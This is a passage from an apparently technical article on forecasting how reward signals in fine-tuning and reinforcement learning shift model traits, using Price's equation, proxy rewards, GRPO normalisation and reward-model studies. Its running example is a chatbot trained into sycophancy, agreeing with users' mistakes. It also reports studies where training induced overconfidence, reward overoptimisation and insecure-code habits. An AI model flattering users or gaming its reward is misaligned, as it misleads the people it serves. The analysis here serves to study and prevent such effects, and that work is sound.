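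For length, the same control improves the estimate. Length's covariance with reward is 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.35, but only 0.20 of this comes from length itself. The other 0.15 arises because detailed replies are both longer and better rewarded. Length's total pressure of 0.35 is larger than its total causal effect because total pressure includes this confounding.

The data do not show whether detail makes replies longer or length makes them more detailed. If asking for longer replies led the chatbot to add detail, the correlations could be the same, but length would have a total effect of 0.35 and detail only 0.30. An experiment can settle the question. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), responses to a request for comprehensive detail won more often than unrestricted ones, and those won more often than responses to a request for brevity. Length could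 change along with detail, so this is closer to a total effect. Asking for more detail within a fixed word count would measure the direct effect of detail, and padding a reply without adding information would isolate the effect of length.

Instructions to a rewriter involve the same choice. RATE tells the rewriter to keep everything else fixed, which aims at a direct effect. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines its ideal edit as one in which other features respond to the changed trait, which gives a total effect. But in practice it tells the language model to change other traits as little as possible, which brings the result closer to a direct effect.

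The same ambiguity arises in biology. Morrissey (2014), in *Selection and evolution of causally-covarying traits*, analysed 1,284 female Soay lambs and found that birth weight had little direct effect on surviving the first winter. But heavier newborns tended to be heavier in August, and August weight had a substantial effect on survival. Under this model, birth weight affects survival through August weight, even though its selection gradient is small. Adding an intermediate trait such as August weight changes the gradient but does not make the prediction wrong, as with the reward regressions in the previous section.

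### Which estimate to use

An analyst forecasting a training run that nobody plans to change should use the covariance between trait and reward among the policy's own responses, whatever its cause. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that best-of-N can make a word more common if the policy's better answers tend to contain it, even when the reward model prefers matched responses without the word.

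Developers need to know the trait's causal effect on the reward to choose a change to the reward or the data. Suppose two reward models both score agreeing replies half a point higher on average, so the linear forecast is the same for both. One model rewards warmth, which is more common in agreeing replies, while the other rewards agreement itself. Teaching the chatbot to correct people as warmly as it agrees with them would remove the pressure to agree from the first model but not from the second.

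Developers can use the direct effect to identify which feature of the reward to repair. The total effect is more useful for planning new training data that would make replies more detailed and let their length change as a result. After editing the reward model, developers can score the policy's responses with it and use the covariance again to forecast the new run.

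## When the measured score is not what training optimises

To forecast a change in a trait, an analyst needs the reward that training uses. Often the analyst has only a substitute, such as human ratings, another reward model or benchmark results. Even when the analyst has the right reward, the training algorithm rescales it, clips it and applies penalties before updating the model. Using a substitute or ignoring these adjustments can change the size of the estimated pressure, and sometimes its sign.

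### A close proxy with the wrong gradient

Many biologists who cannot count offspring measure body size or growth instead, and justify the choice by showing that larger individuals tend to have more offspring. *Inference of selection gradients using performance measures as fitness proxies* (Franklin and Morrissey, 2017) proves that this justification is not enough.

Let y be the proxy, scaled so that its mean is 1, and suppose that average fitness for a given y is

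W = m + n·y

Suppose also that one extra unit of a trait raises y by b, and that the trait affects fitness only through y. Then:

1. An analyst who treats y as relative fitness gets a gradient of b.
2. The extra unit of the trait actually raises fitness by n·b.
3. Mean fitness is m + n, because y has a mean of 1.
4. Selection gradients use relative fitness, so the true gradient is n·b / (m + n).

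Dividing the proxy's gradient by the true one gives

(m + n) / n

The ratio equals 1 only if m is zero, meaning the line relating fitness to the proxy passes through the origin. Suppose a plant of average height has 10 seeds, a plant of half that height has none, and every plant lies exactly on the line through those points. Then m is −10 and n is 20. The correlation between height and seeds is perfect, but the height-based gradient is only half the true one. Scatter around the line would lower the correlation without changing m or n, so the correlation does not measure this error. Franklin and Morrissey found 19 publications that used such proxies, and none of them considered the intercept.

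They suspect that the proxy usually understates selection. If an organism must reach a minimum size before it can reproduce, the intercept will be negative and the proxy will be too low.

A test of this in thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, used the height of the flower stalk as the proxy and the number of fruits as fitness. The line relating the two looked nearly straight. In relative units, it had an intercept of −0.47 and a slope of 1.47, although it had seemed to pass close to the origin. This gives a ratio of 0.68, so height-based gradients should be about a third too small. The table compares the results for two traits.

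| | Day the flower stalk appeared | Number of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Height used as fitness | −0.114 | 0.279 |
| Height gradient × 1.47 | −0.168 | 0.411 |
| Fruit number used as fitness | −0.244 | 0.451 |

The middle row shows Arnold's 1983 fix, which multiplies the trait's effect on the proxy by the proxy's effect on relative fitness. The two effects can be measured in different individuals, or even different studies, so a biologist could measure the first in the field and take the second from published work.

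The correction misses any path from a trait to fruit that bypasses the proxy. Early flowering went with more fruit even among plants of the same height, and the corrected gradient for flowering day is still about 30 per cent too small. For leaf number the remaining gap is small, and it almost disappears (0.446) when the relationship between height and fruit is allowed to curve. The intercept shrinks every trait's gradient in the same proportion, so traits can still be compared, but the paths that bypass the proxy differ between traits and distort the comparison.

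The error can also be small. Franklin and Morrissey had enough information to correct only one of the published studies. That study used the biomass of jewelweed plants, and its gradients were about 6 per cent too small.

### The same condition in training

Franklin and Morrissey deal only with organisms. The extension to AI training that follows is original and rests on algebra, not on experiments.

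Filtered fine-tuning is the closest parallel. Suppose a team keeps each response with probability m + n·y, where y is a quality score with a mean of 1. On average it keeps a share m + n, so by Price's formula the trait level changes by

n·Cov(s, y) / (m + n)

An analyst who used y as relative fitness would forecast Cov(s, y), which is again wrong by a factor of (m + n) / n.

Suppose the chatbot that accepts a user's mistake in 20 per cent of its replies gets an average quality score of 1.4 when it agrees and 0.9 when it corrects the user. The covariance between agreement and score is 0.08. If the team keeps each reply with probability 0.5y, where y is its score, agreement among the kept replies is 28 per cent, as the proxy predicts. If the team instead keeps each reply with probability 0.4 + 0.1y, it still keeps half of all replies, and the score still correlates perfectly with the chance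 of being kept. But agreement rises only to 21.6 per cent, so the predicted increase is five times too large.

If the reward is r = m + n·y, where y is the proxy, the intercept m has no effect under the exponential tilt because it cancels within each prompt, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. The scale n remains, so training on r with tilt strength β has the same effect as training on y with tilt strength βn. If each point of the proxy is worth half a point of reward, using the proxy in place of the reward makes the pressure look twice as strong as it is.

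A scale that varies between prompts can reverse the sign of the forecast. Suppose the proxy's covariance with agreement is 0.08 on half the prompts and −0.04 on the other half, averaging 0.02. If the scale n is 0.25 on the first half and 2 on the second, the covariances with reward are 0.02 and −0.08, averaging −0.03. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only rankings.

Few proxies determine the reward exactly. Writing e for the part of the reward that the proxy does not capture,

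Cov(s, r) = n·Cov(s, y) + Cov(s, e)

The last term corresponds to the paths that bypassed height in thale cress, and it can be large even for a good proxy. Suppose the proxy correlates with the reward at 0.9, and a trait correlates with the proxy at 0.2. The trait's correlation with the reward could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.61.

If the reward is practical to compute only for a sample of responses, the analyst can score that sample with both the reward and the proxy, centre all the variables by prompt, and regress the reward on the proxy and the trait together. The proxy's coefficient estimates n. If the trait also has a substantial coefficient, the proxy misses part of the pressure on the trait.

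When training rewards correct answers, the analyst needs to know whether each response was correct. A model's published benchmark accuracy is not a substitute, because it is a single number and cannot covary with anything. Even per-response correctness may omit part of the reward. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for following a required format. A fifth of responses are verbose, and these are correct as often as the others but follow the format 20 percentage points more often. Correctness then has no covariance with verbosity, but the reward has a covariance of 0.016 with it, all of it from the format.

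### From biased raters to a biased reward

Developers train many reward models on human comparisons, so an analyst might use the raters' choices to estimate which traits the reward model will favour. Shapira and colleagues derive the condition under which this works for one such trait, agreeing with a user's mistake.

Only *mixed pairs*, in which one reply agrees with the mistake and the other corrects it, can show whether raters favour agreement. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. The measure of bias is

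B = the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

with replies weighted by how often the policy produces them. Reward models usually assume that these log-odds equal the difference between the two replies' rewards. If the raters' preferences really have this form, and the reward model fits them perfectly, averaging over mixed pairs makes B equal to the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. Weak training then raises agreement on a prompt exactly when B is positive. In the running example, the half-point advantage for agreement would result if raters chose the agreeing reply 62 per cent of the time in every mixed pair.

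Agreement can win most comparisons even when B is negative, so its win rate is not a safe substitute for B. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing replies beat correcting ones 60 per cent of the time, and the rest are so bad that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of comparisons, but B is about −0.1, so the reward model penalises agreement on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that B can be negative however close the win rate is to 100 per cent, provided agreement loses the remaining comparisons by a large enough margin.

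Real preferences may not fit any single set of rewards. Raters might prefer A to B and B to C but also C to A, for example. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is 0.316 but the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.066 points lower. They also bound the error. If every actual and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, then

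reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 3 percentage points, the correction is 0.33. The reward gap must be at least 0.17 if B is 0.5, but it could be positive or negative if B is 0.2.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are more biased towards agreement when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may hold the mistaken belief it expresses. If so, comparisons by independent raters would understate the bias of a reward model trained on users' own choices.

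### What a reward model inherits

The result for mixed pairs assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any preference. In practice, developers build a reward model by further training a language model, and it keeps some of that model's tendencies.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored single-word answers to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The language models they were built on showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

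These reward models could have differed because their developers used different data. To rule that out, the researchers trained their own from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stabilised about a third of the way through. In further runs, closing the gap seemed to require about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000, so that number is not a general threshold. A gap also remained between two publicly available reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

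The experiment used single words rather than full replies, so it does not establish how much these differences would affect a chatbot's behaviour. But it does show that the same comparisons can produce different rewards, so an analyst cannot fully predict the reward from the comparisons alone. Substituting one reward model for another is also risky, even when both come from the same data. Wherever possible, the analyst should score responses with the reward model that training will use.

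### What GRPO does to the pressure

Having the right reward does not settle what the algorithm will do with it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation means that, with many responses per prompt, the pressure on a trait becomes

Cov(s, r) / σ_r = correlation of s and r × σ_s

where σ_r and σ_s are the standard deviations of the reward and the trait among responses to that prompt. The scale of the reward drops out, so a proxy with the wrong n does no harm here if it is otherwise exact.

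The division can also magnify trivial differences. If every agreeing reply earns 1.0 and every correcting reply earns 0.5, the correlation is 1 and the pressure on agreement is 0.4. If agreeing replies earn 0.51 and correcting replies earn 0.50, the covariance is 50 times smaller but the pressure is still 0.4. Other differences in reward would normally outweigh such a small gap. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which limits the effect when rewards are almost identical.

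When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the standard deviation of the scores depends only on the pass rate p, the share of answers that are right. The normalised scores of right and wrong answers then differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50 per cent, 3.3 at 90 per cent and 10 at 99 per cent. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) identify this difference as the source of GRPO's tendency to weight questions by difficulty.

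Other algorithms weight questions differently. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms climb different functions of p. REINFORCE, the basic method of making rewarded responses more likely, climbs p itself. Rejection sampling, which is filtered fine-tuning on correct answers, climbs approximately log p. GRPO climbs approximately 2·arcsin(√p). The slopes of these functions give the amount by which each algorithm multiplies a trait's covariance with correctness:

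| Pass rate | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain accuracy, and they note that a sufficiently flexible policy would reach the same optimum under all of them, with every answer correct. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that GRPO's division helps in practice because it adapts the step size to each question. Even if accuracy ends up the same, the choice of algorithm can change the side effects, because many different policies answer every question correctly and some are wordier or more confident than others.

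The weighting can reverse the direction of the pressure. Suppose that on hard questions, with a pass rate of 50 per cent, a confident tone has a covariance of −0.01 with correctness. On an equal number of easy questions, with a pass rate of 99 per cent, the covariance is 0.003. The average is −0.0035, so REINFORCE would at first make the model less confident. GRPO doubles the first covariance and multiplies the second by ten, which makes the average about +0.005, so it would at first make the model more confident.

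That calculation assumes large groups. In a small group, the answers to an easy question are often all correct, which makes every normalised score zero. Bay and Yearick give the probability that a group of G answers is unanimous, meaning all correct or all wrong, as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate. For eight answers at a pass rate of 99 per cent, this is 92 per cent. With groups of eight, the average pressure on confidence in the example is about −0.005, so it has the same sign as under REINFORCE. Unanimous groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous for a set of 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates.

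Very small groups distort the reward in another way. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Suppose half of agreeing replies earn 2, half earn 0, and all correcting replies earn 0.5. The covariance between agreement and reward is 0.08, and with large groups GRPO would push agreement up. With groups of two, agreeing replies score higher in half of their comparisons with correcting ones and lower in the other half, so the pressure on agreement is zero.

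Losing the size of the difference between rewards can reverse what the reward was designed to encourage. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, one response gives it 80 per cent and another gives it 95 per cent. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response gave to the actual outcome. The accurate forecast earns 0.14 more on average, but the overconfident one scores slightly higher 80 per cent of the time and much lower 20 per cent of the time. If GRPO compares just these two responses, it favours overconfidence because it gives the small gains and large losses equal weight. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found the same bias in trained models, which became overconfident under standard GRPO but gave calibrated predictions when rewards were not divided by their standard deviation.

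Removing the division can stop a model from learning a trait that the reward explicitly favours. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, standard GRPO raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 5 to 76 per cent. When only the division was removed, the share fell to zero, although accuracy was almost the same. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

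An analyst who knows the algorithm can account for most of these effects by sampling saved responses in groups of the size used in training and normalising their rewards as training would. The average product of trait score and normalised reward then replaces the covariance. But for the ideal KL-regularised policy, Shapira and colleagues centre rewards within each prompt without rescaling them, so that β means the same thing on every prompt.

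### Clipping, the KL penalty and random rewards

Many algorithms reuse a batch of responses for several updates, and clipping limits how much those updates can change the model. For each token, the algorithm divides the current probability by the probability when the response was sampled. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if a rewarded token started at 10 per cent, clipping removes the incentive to raise its probability above 12 per cent.

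On the first update from a batch, the ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the estimates need no correction. On later updates, a response with a moderate reward and one with a very high reward may both reach the clipping limit, and then the higher reward makes no further difference until the next batch.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the lower clipping limit makes outputs more varied and the upper limit makes them less varied, a bias that plain REINFORCE avoids. When outputs become less varied, traits usually vary less too, so later updates have less variation to act on.

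The KL penalty has no effect at the very start of training, because the policy has not yet moved. It grows as the policy changes, so an analyst who looks only at the reward will overestimate the remaining pressure. In the example where agreeing replies earn 1.0 and correcting ones 0.5, with β = 4, a rise in agreement from 20 to 40 per cent raises its covariance with reward from 0.08 to 0.12. But the penalty then cancels half of the 0.5 reward advantage, so the actual pressure falls to 0.06. At 65 per cent agreement, the ideal end point, the penalty cancels the whole advantage. During a run, the analyst should therefore subtract (1/β) log(current probability / starting probability) from each response's reward.

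GRPO usually applies the penalty after dividing the reward by its standard deviation. The effective tilt strength is then roughly β/σ_r, which is higher on prompts where rewards vary little.

Experiments with random rewards show that a model can change even when the reward favours nothing. If a coin toss decides each reward, every trait has an expected covariance of zero with the reward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs with responses from the later checkpoint, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points for the later checkpoint and 2.9 for the earlier one.

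Researchers disagree about the cause. Mao and colleagues describe one proposal that clipping favours behaviour that is already likely for the model, and another that rewards given to wrong answers by chance harm more accurate models less. Neither explains why identical responses and rewards affected two models so differently. A short training run with random rewards is a useful control because it measures how much a trait changes when the reward contains no information about it.

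### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as people or a trusted reward would. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, training will be slow however accurate the ranking is. The paper's lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance of the reward raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the bound ten times as long.

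The same conclusion holds for any trait, because the size of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If σ_r is 0.01 and σ_s is 0.4, the total pressure on the trait is at most 0.004 in either direction. Training on a reward with little variance therefore strengthens both wanted and unwanted traits slowly.

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a high-quality reward model as the "ground truth". They trained five other reward models to imitate it and made a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were closer together. After rescaling, the sixth model's reward had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imitations. Training on it raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through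 the training prompts, an imitation worked better than the ground truth itself. In longer runs, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the imitations and sometimes fell, a form of overoptimisation.

These runs used RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. If a reward model shrank all reward differences within a prompt by the same factor, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore them, so GRPO should be less sensitive to this problem. But real reward models rarely shrink all differences equally, and Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO.

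A reward model's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses it ranks. The imitation trained only on other models' responses correctly ranked 76 per cent of pairs from other models, but only 59 per cent of pairs from the policy in training. The imitation trained only on the policy's own responses correctly ranked 63 per cent of pairs from other models and 66 per cent of the policy's. A standard benchmark would have scored the first imitation higher, even though it was less accurate on the responses that training would score.

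Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. But high variance does not make a reward model accurate. Among four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy tested. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, not the largest gains in the ground-truth reward.

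## Comparing estimates with what training did

There are two ways to test an estimate of pressure. *Accounting* uses the model's probabilities before and after an update to explain a change that has already happened. *Forecasting* uses only what the analyst could know beforehand, such as the starting policy, the reward and the training settings. Suppose the chatbot's rate of accepting users' mistakes rises from 20 to 24 per cent. In accounting, the analyst calculates the 4-point rise from the change in each sampled reply's probability. To forecast the rise, the analyst has to start from the rewards and assume something about how training turns them into probabilities. Accounting doesn't rely on that assumption, so its success is no evidence that the assumption is right.

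### Accounting for a change

Soubki and colleagues ran three accounting experiments. In the simplest, they trained their table of prompts and responses with 2,000 GRPO updates. The running total of Price covariances matched the actual trait level for every starting trait level they tried and every correlation between the trait and the hidden quality score.

The curves could hardly have failed to match, because every probability in a table is known, so there is nothing to estimate and Price's equation holds exactly. They would also have matched under a different reward, a different algorithm or a faulty training program. Similarly, *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, splits each update into a selection part and a transmission part, and in 1,600 simulated rounds the parts added up to the whole within the precision of computer arithmetic. This confirms that the program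 does its sums correctly, but the parts would have added up whatever the outcome of training.

The test is more informative with a language model, because the analyst can't list every response and has to estimate the covariance from a sample. Soubki and colleagues used the table, where they knew the true answer, to measure the error that sampling introduces. With at least 64 responses per update, the estimated final total was within 0.0052 of the true value. With fewer, the error reached 0.0244.

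They then turned to the arithmetic questions with suggested answers, using a half-billion-parameter model. After each of 100 updates, they took two replies to each of 512 questions from the pre-update model and computed how much more likely the update had made those replies. They did this once with the original wrong suggestion in the prompt and once with a different wrong suggestion. They subtracted one covariance from the other to estimate how much that update changed suggestion-following, then added up the 100 estimates to get the total change. For comparison, they also measured suggestion-following directly every five updates, using newly sampled replies.

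The totals, averaged over three runs, were within 0.033 of the measured change in all six conditions, on a scale where 0 means the suggestion has no effect and 1 means the model always copies it. Sampling noise could explain much of the gap. With 1,024 replies for each version of the questions, a directly measured change has a standard error of up to about 0.03 in a single run.

Several practical mistakes would have spoiled this match. If the researchers had sampled replies at one temperature and computed probabilities at another, the weights would have belonged to a different policy. Changing the scoring rule halfway through would have added a term that the covariance leaves out. A close match makes large errors of these kinds unlikely, but it does not show that the reward caused the change, because the calculation never uses a reward. The match would have been just as close if the trait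 had drifted for an unrelated reason.

### Traits inside the model

In the remaining experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked sparse-autoencoder features in a two-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Five of the features correlated positively with correct answers, five correlated negatively, and another five, used as controls, did not correlate. When they trained only the layers above the one they measured, the estimated and measured changes in the ten correlated features had an average correlation of 0.98 over three runs, with a regression slope of 1.02. The slope matters because the correlation would have been just as high if every estimate had been half the right size. Without the first three updates, in which the features changed most, the correlation was 0.97 and the slope was 1.11.

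Training all the layers made the accounting harder. The same text could now get a different feature score after an update, so the transmission term was no longer zero. The team also compared checkpoints three updates apart instead of one, and the model's probabilities changed a lot in the first of these intervals, so a few replies had most of the total weight. The usual measure of this concentration is the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It fell to between 6 and 12, out of 512 replies. The average weight should be 1, but in the three runs it was 0.94, 0.57 and 0.26.

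After the researchers corrected for this by dividing by the average weight, the estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.999, with a slope of 1.08. This correlation overstates how well the method works, because the first interval had by far the largest changes and largely determines the fit. Without that interval, the correlation is 0.90.

One feature correlated positively with correct answers before training, yet its level fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates in every run. Splitting this change into its two terms showed that selection raised the level by about 0.10, as the correlation would suggest, while changes in the model's internal representation lowered the feature's score on unchanged text by about 0.15. Fresh samples confirmed the signs of both terms. A forecast based on the feature's covariance with reward would have correctly predicted the effect of selection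 but missed the overall fall.

The fresh samples also showed that one weighted estimate was wrong. For one control feature in one run, the estimate of selection was +0.009, but the direct measurement was −0.042. When the effective sample size is this small, the analyst should use checkpoints that are closer together or draw more replies.

### What a forecast would have needed

Accounting comes too late to give a warning, but the suggestion experiment is simple enough to work out what a forecast would have looked like. Suppose the model starts by guessing at random among the four options. When the suggestion is right, picking it always earns the reward, and the covariance between picking it and reward is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. When the suggestion is wrong, picking it never earns the reward, and the covariance is −0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0625. The average depends on how often the training suggestions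 are right:

| Suggestions right in training | Average covariance | Response to wrong suggestions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.038 | almost no effect |
| 25% | 0 | almost no effect |
| 50% | +0.063 | follows nearly all |
| 75% | +0.125 | follows nearly all |
| 90% | +0.163 | follows nearly all |

The rough forecast gets the direction right wherever the behaviour changed a lot. When the suggested option is correct 10 per cent of the time, the forecast implies that the model should learn to avoid it, but the model did not noticeably do so. The incentive was weak, since a guesser who always avoids the suggestion would be right 30 per cent of the time instead of 25.

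All the test questions carried wrong suggestions, and on such questions the covariance is −0.0625 in every row of the table. An analyst who scored only replies to the test questions would therefore have predicted less suggestion-following in every condition, and would have been badly wrong in three of them. What the model learned from right suggestions carried over to wrong ones, so the covariance has the correct sign only when it is computed over the full mixture of training prompts.

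The maths features allow a similar check, since Soubki and colleagues chose them before training began. With the lower layers frozen, features that correlated positively with correct answers generally rose, those that correlated negatively generally fell, and the controls changed little. The starting correlations predicted the direction of change better than its size. Most of the change happened within about five updates, although the model kept getting more answers right after that.

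### Forecasting repeated selection

A researcher working alone for five weeks in 2026 ran a more direct test of forecasting. The researcher fine-tuned models of 4 and 7 billion parameters to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code, then trained them further in repeated rounds. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt, and a judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it rated highest. The researcher then trained the model on the kept answers and measured the trait again on held-out prompts. The trait was the share of answers that chose the risky gamble for the gambling models, and how insecure the coding habits they described were, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the insecure-code models.

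The forecast used two numbers. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates for a prompt, and *agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. (This is the judge's agreement with the trait, and has nothing to do with a chatbot agreeing with its user.) The rule is

average trait of kept answers − average trait of all candidates ≈ spread × agreement

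The estimate has no fitted constant. It doesn't need one if the judge's scores are roughly normally distributed, because the best two of six are then on average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the constant close to 1. A loop that kept only the best of six would need a factor of about 1.27.

Suppose the chatbot accepts a user's mistake in 20 per cent of its replies to each prompt, which gives a spread of 0.4, and that the judge's preferences have a correlation of 0.3 with acceptance. The acceptance rate should then be about 12 percentage points higher among the kept replies, and a model that imitates them should end the round at about 32 per cent.

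In 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in the gap between kept answers and all candidates. The second part of the forecast is that the model will move to the average of what it trains on. Over 340 rounds, this prediction had a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. It is only partly a forecast, because it uses the judge's choices from that round.

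Forecasting whole runs was a much harder test. The researcher measured spread, agreement and the make-up of the candidate pool in the first round only, then applied the rule repeatedly with those numbers fixed. The mean error in the final trait value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

Predicting no change is an easy baseline to beat when traits move this far. A harder baseline would be to predict that each run ends near whichever extreme the judge prefers, but the published results do not include that comparison. Still, an average error of 12 points on a 100-point scale, from measurements in a single round, would be useful to anyone deciding whether to start a run.

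The researcher also simulated the uncertainty by adding noise for the limited number of sampled answers, the judge's choices and imperfect training. The resulting bands should have contained 80 per cent of the observed final values but contained 89 per cent, so they were, if anything, a little too wide. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones, 1.22 times per run compared with 1.20. Because the researcher based the amount of noise on errors measured in the experiments, these results are weaker evidence than they would have been if the bands had been fixed in advance.

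Most of the remaining error arose because agreement drifted. A judge's correlation with a trait depends on the candidates in front of it, and training changes the candidates. A judge might prefer cautious answers mainly because the risky ones are careless. Once training has removed the careless answers, the judge may have no preference left. In the chatbot example, holding spread at 0.4 and agreement at 0.3 gives 68 per cent after four rounds. If agreement fell to 0.1 after the second round, the result would be 52 per cent. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, drift sent some runs up and others down, and no forecast that holds agreement fixed could have separated them. Measuring agreement again each round would catch the drift, but each forecast would cover fewer rounds.

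Two interventions fit the idea that these quantities drive the change. One run had stalled because its candidates had become too similar. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the trait began to change again. In another run, which had climbed almost to the top of the scale, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer. This set agreement to −1, and the run reversed direction. Each intervention was a single experiment. The loop is a form of filtered fine-tuning, in which the filter directly determines the training data, so the errors may not be as small in reinforcement learning.

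### Testing the sign with best-of-N

Shapira and colleagues tested only the direction of the change, but on a behaviour closer to the running example. On 30 to 40 per cent of questions, replies written under an instruction to agree with the user scored higher than replies that corrected the user. This share was similar for three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the language model's first answer and asked whether it was sure than when the user tentatively suggested an answer.

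In their best-of-N test, agreement moved in the direction the reward favoured. The test used replies from a different model, which had not been instructed to agree or disagree. The result is informative because a reward gap measured on one model's instructed replies predicted the direction of the change in another model's ordinary replies. If the researchers had measured the gap on the same replies that best-of-N chose from, the best-of-N formula would have almost guaranteed this result.

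Instructing the model to write both kinds of reply solves the problem of rare behaviour, because every question gets 64 examples of each kind. But the two sets may differ in confidence or warmth as well as in agreement, because the instruction to agree ruled out admitting that the user could be wrong, while the instruction to correct required putting accuracy first. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment.

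An equal split also gives the wrong estimate of the size of the push. If agreeing replies earn half a point more, the covariance in a half-and-half sample is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, compared with 0.08 for the chatbot that naturally agrees 20 per cent of the time. An analyst can measure the reward gap on instructed replies, but has to measure the rate of agreement on natural ones.

The evidence on actual training is thinner. Shapira and colleagues compared a public 8-billion-parameter model before and after PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that it agreed with mistakes more often afterwards. This fits their theory only loosely, because the reward opposed agreement on most questions, and counting questions alone would have predicted less agreement. The average covariance could still have been positive if the gaps were larger on the questions where the reward favoured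 agreement, but the overall comparison doesn't show whether they were.

### Testing the size in reinforcement learning

The best test of whether estimates have the right size comes from Wang and colleagues, who edited reward models. They compared each edited model with a placebo, a copy retrained on the same texts to reproduce the original scores, so any side effect of retraining would appear in both.

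In their headline result, the covariance forecast explained 82 per cent of the standardised change. That figure relies on one coefficient per feature, fitted to the runs themselves, so it tests the forecasts' proportions but not their absolute size. The fitted coefficients were 47 for headers and bold text, 41 for list markers and 49 for length, whereas the KL penalty in those runs corresponded to a tilt strength β of 200. Multiplying the covariance by this nominal β would have forecast changes four to five times too large after 200 steps, though it would have got every stable direction right.

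The researchers therefore froze the coefficients and, without fitting anything to the new runs, applied them to a problem in which one of three better-trained reward models replaced the original. The forecasts had the right sign for all seven changes whose predicted sign was the same for every starting policy, and they explained 66 per cent of the standardised change. For a further batch of runs trained with GRPO, the researchers used the covariance with normalised reward. All 22 forecasts that met the same condition had the right sign, and the method explained 75 per cent of the change.

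A short trial run can give a misleading picture of a longer one. Wang and colleagues also forecast how each edit would affect the gap between the training reward and a reward from stronger judges. The rank correlation between the forecast and observed order of six edits was 0.94 after 20 to 30 steps, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. A team that stopped at step 30 would have ranked these edits in nearly the reverse of their later order, although the forecasts for formatting and length still held.

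*PoEM* (2026) previews a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards to approximate what training on the new one would produce. It needs the new reward only on a small calibration set. The preview is reliable only if the existing policies cover the direction in which the new reward pushes. The experiments changed the reward but kept the training prompts the same. A team that has already trained on many rewards could use this method to check a covariance forecast.

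### Larger models

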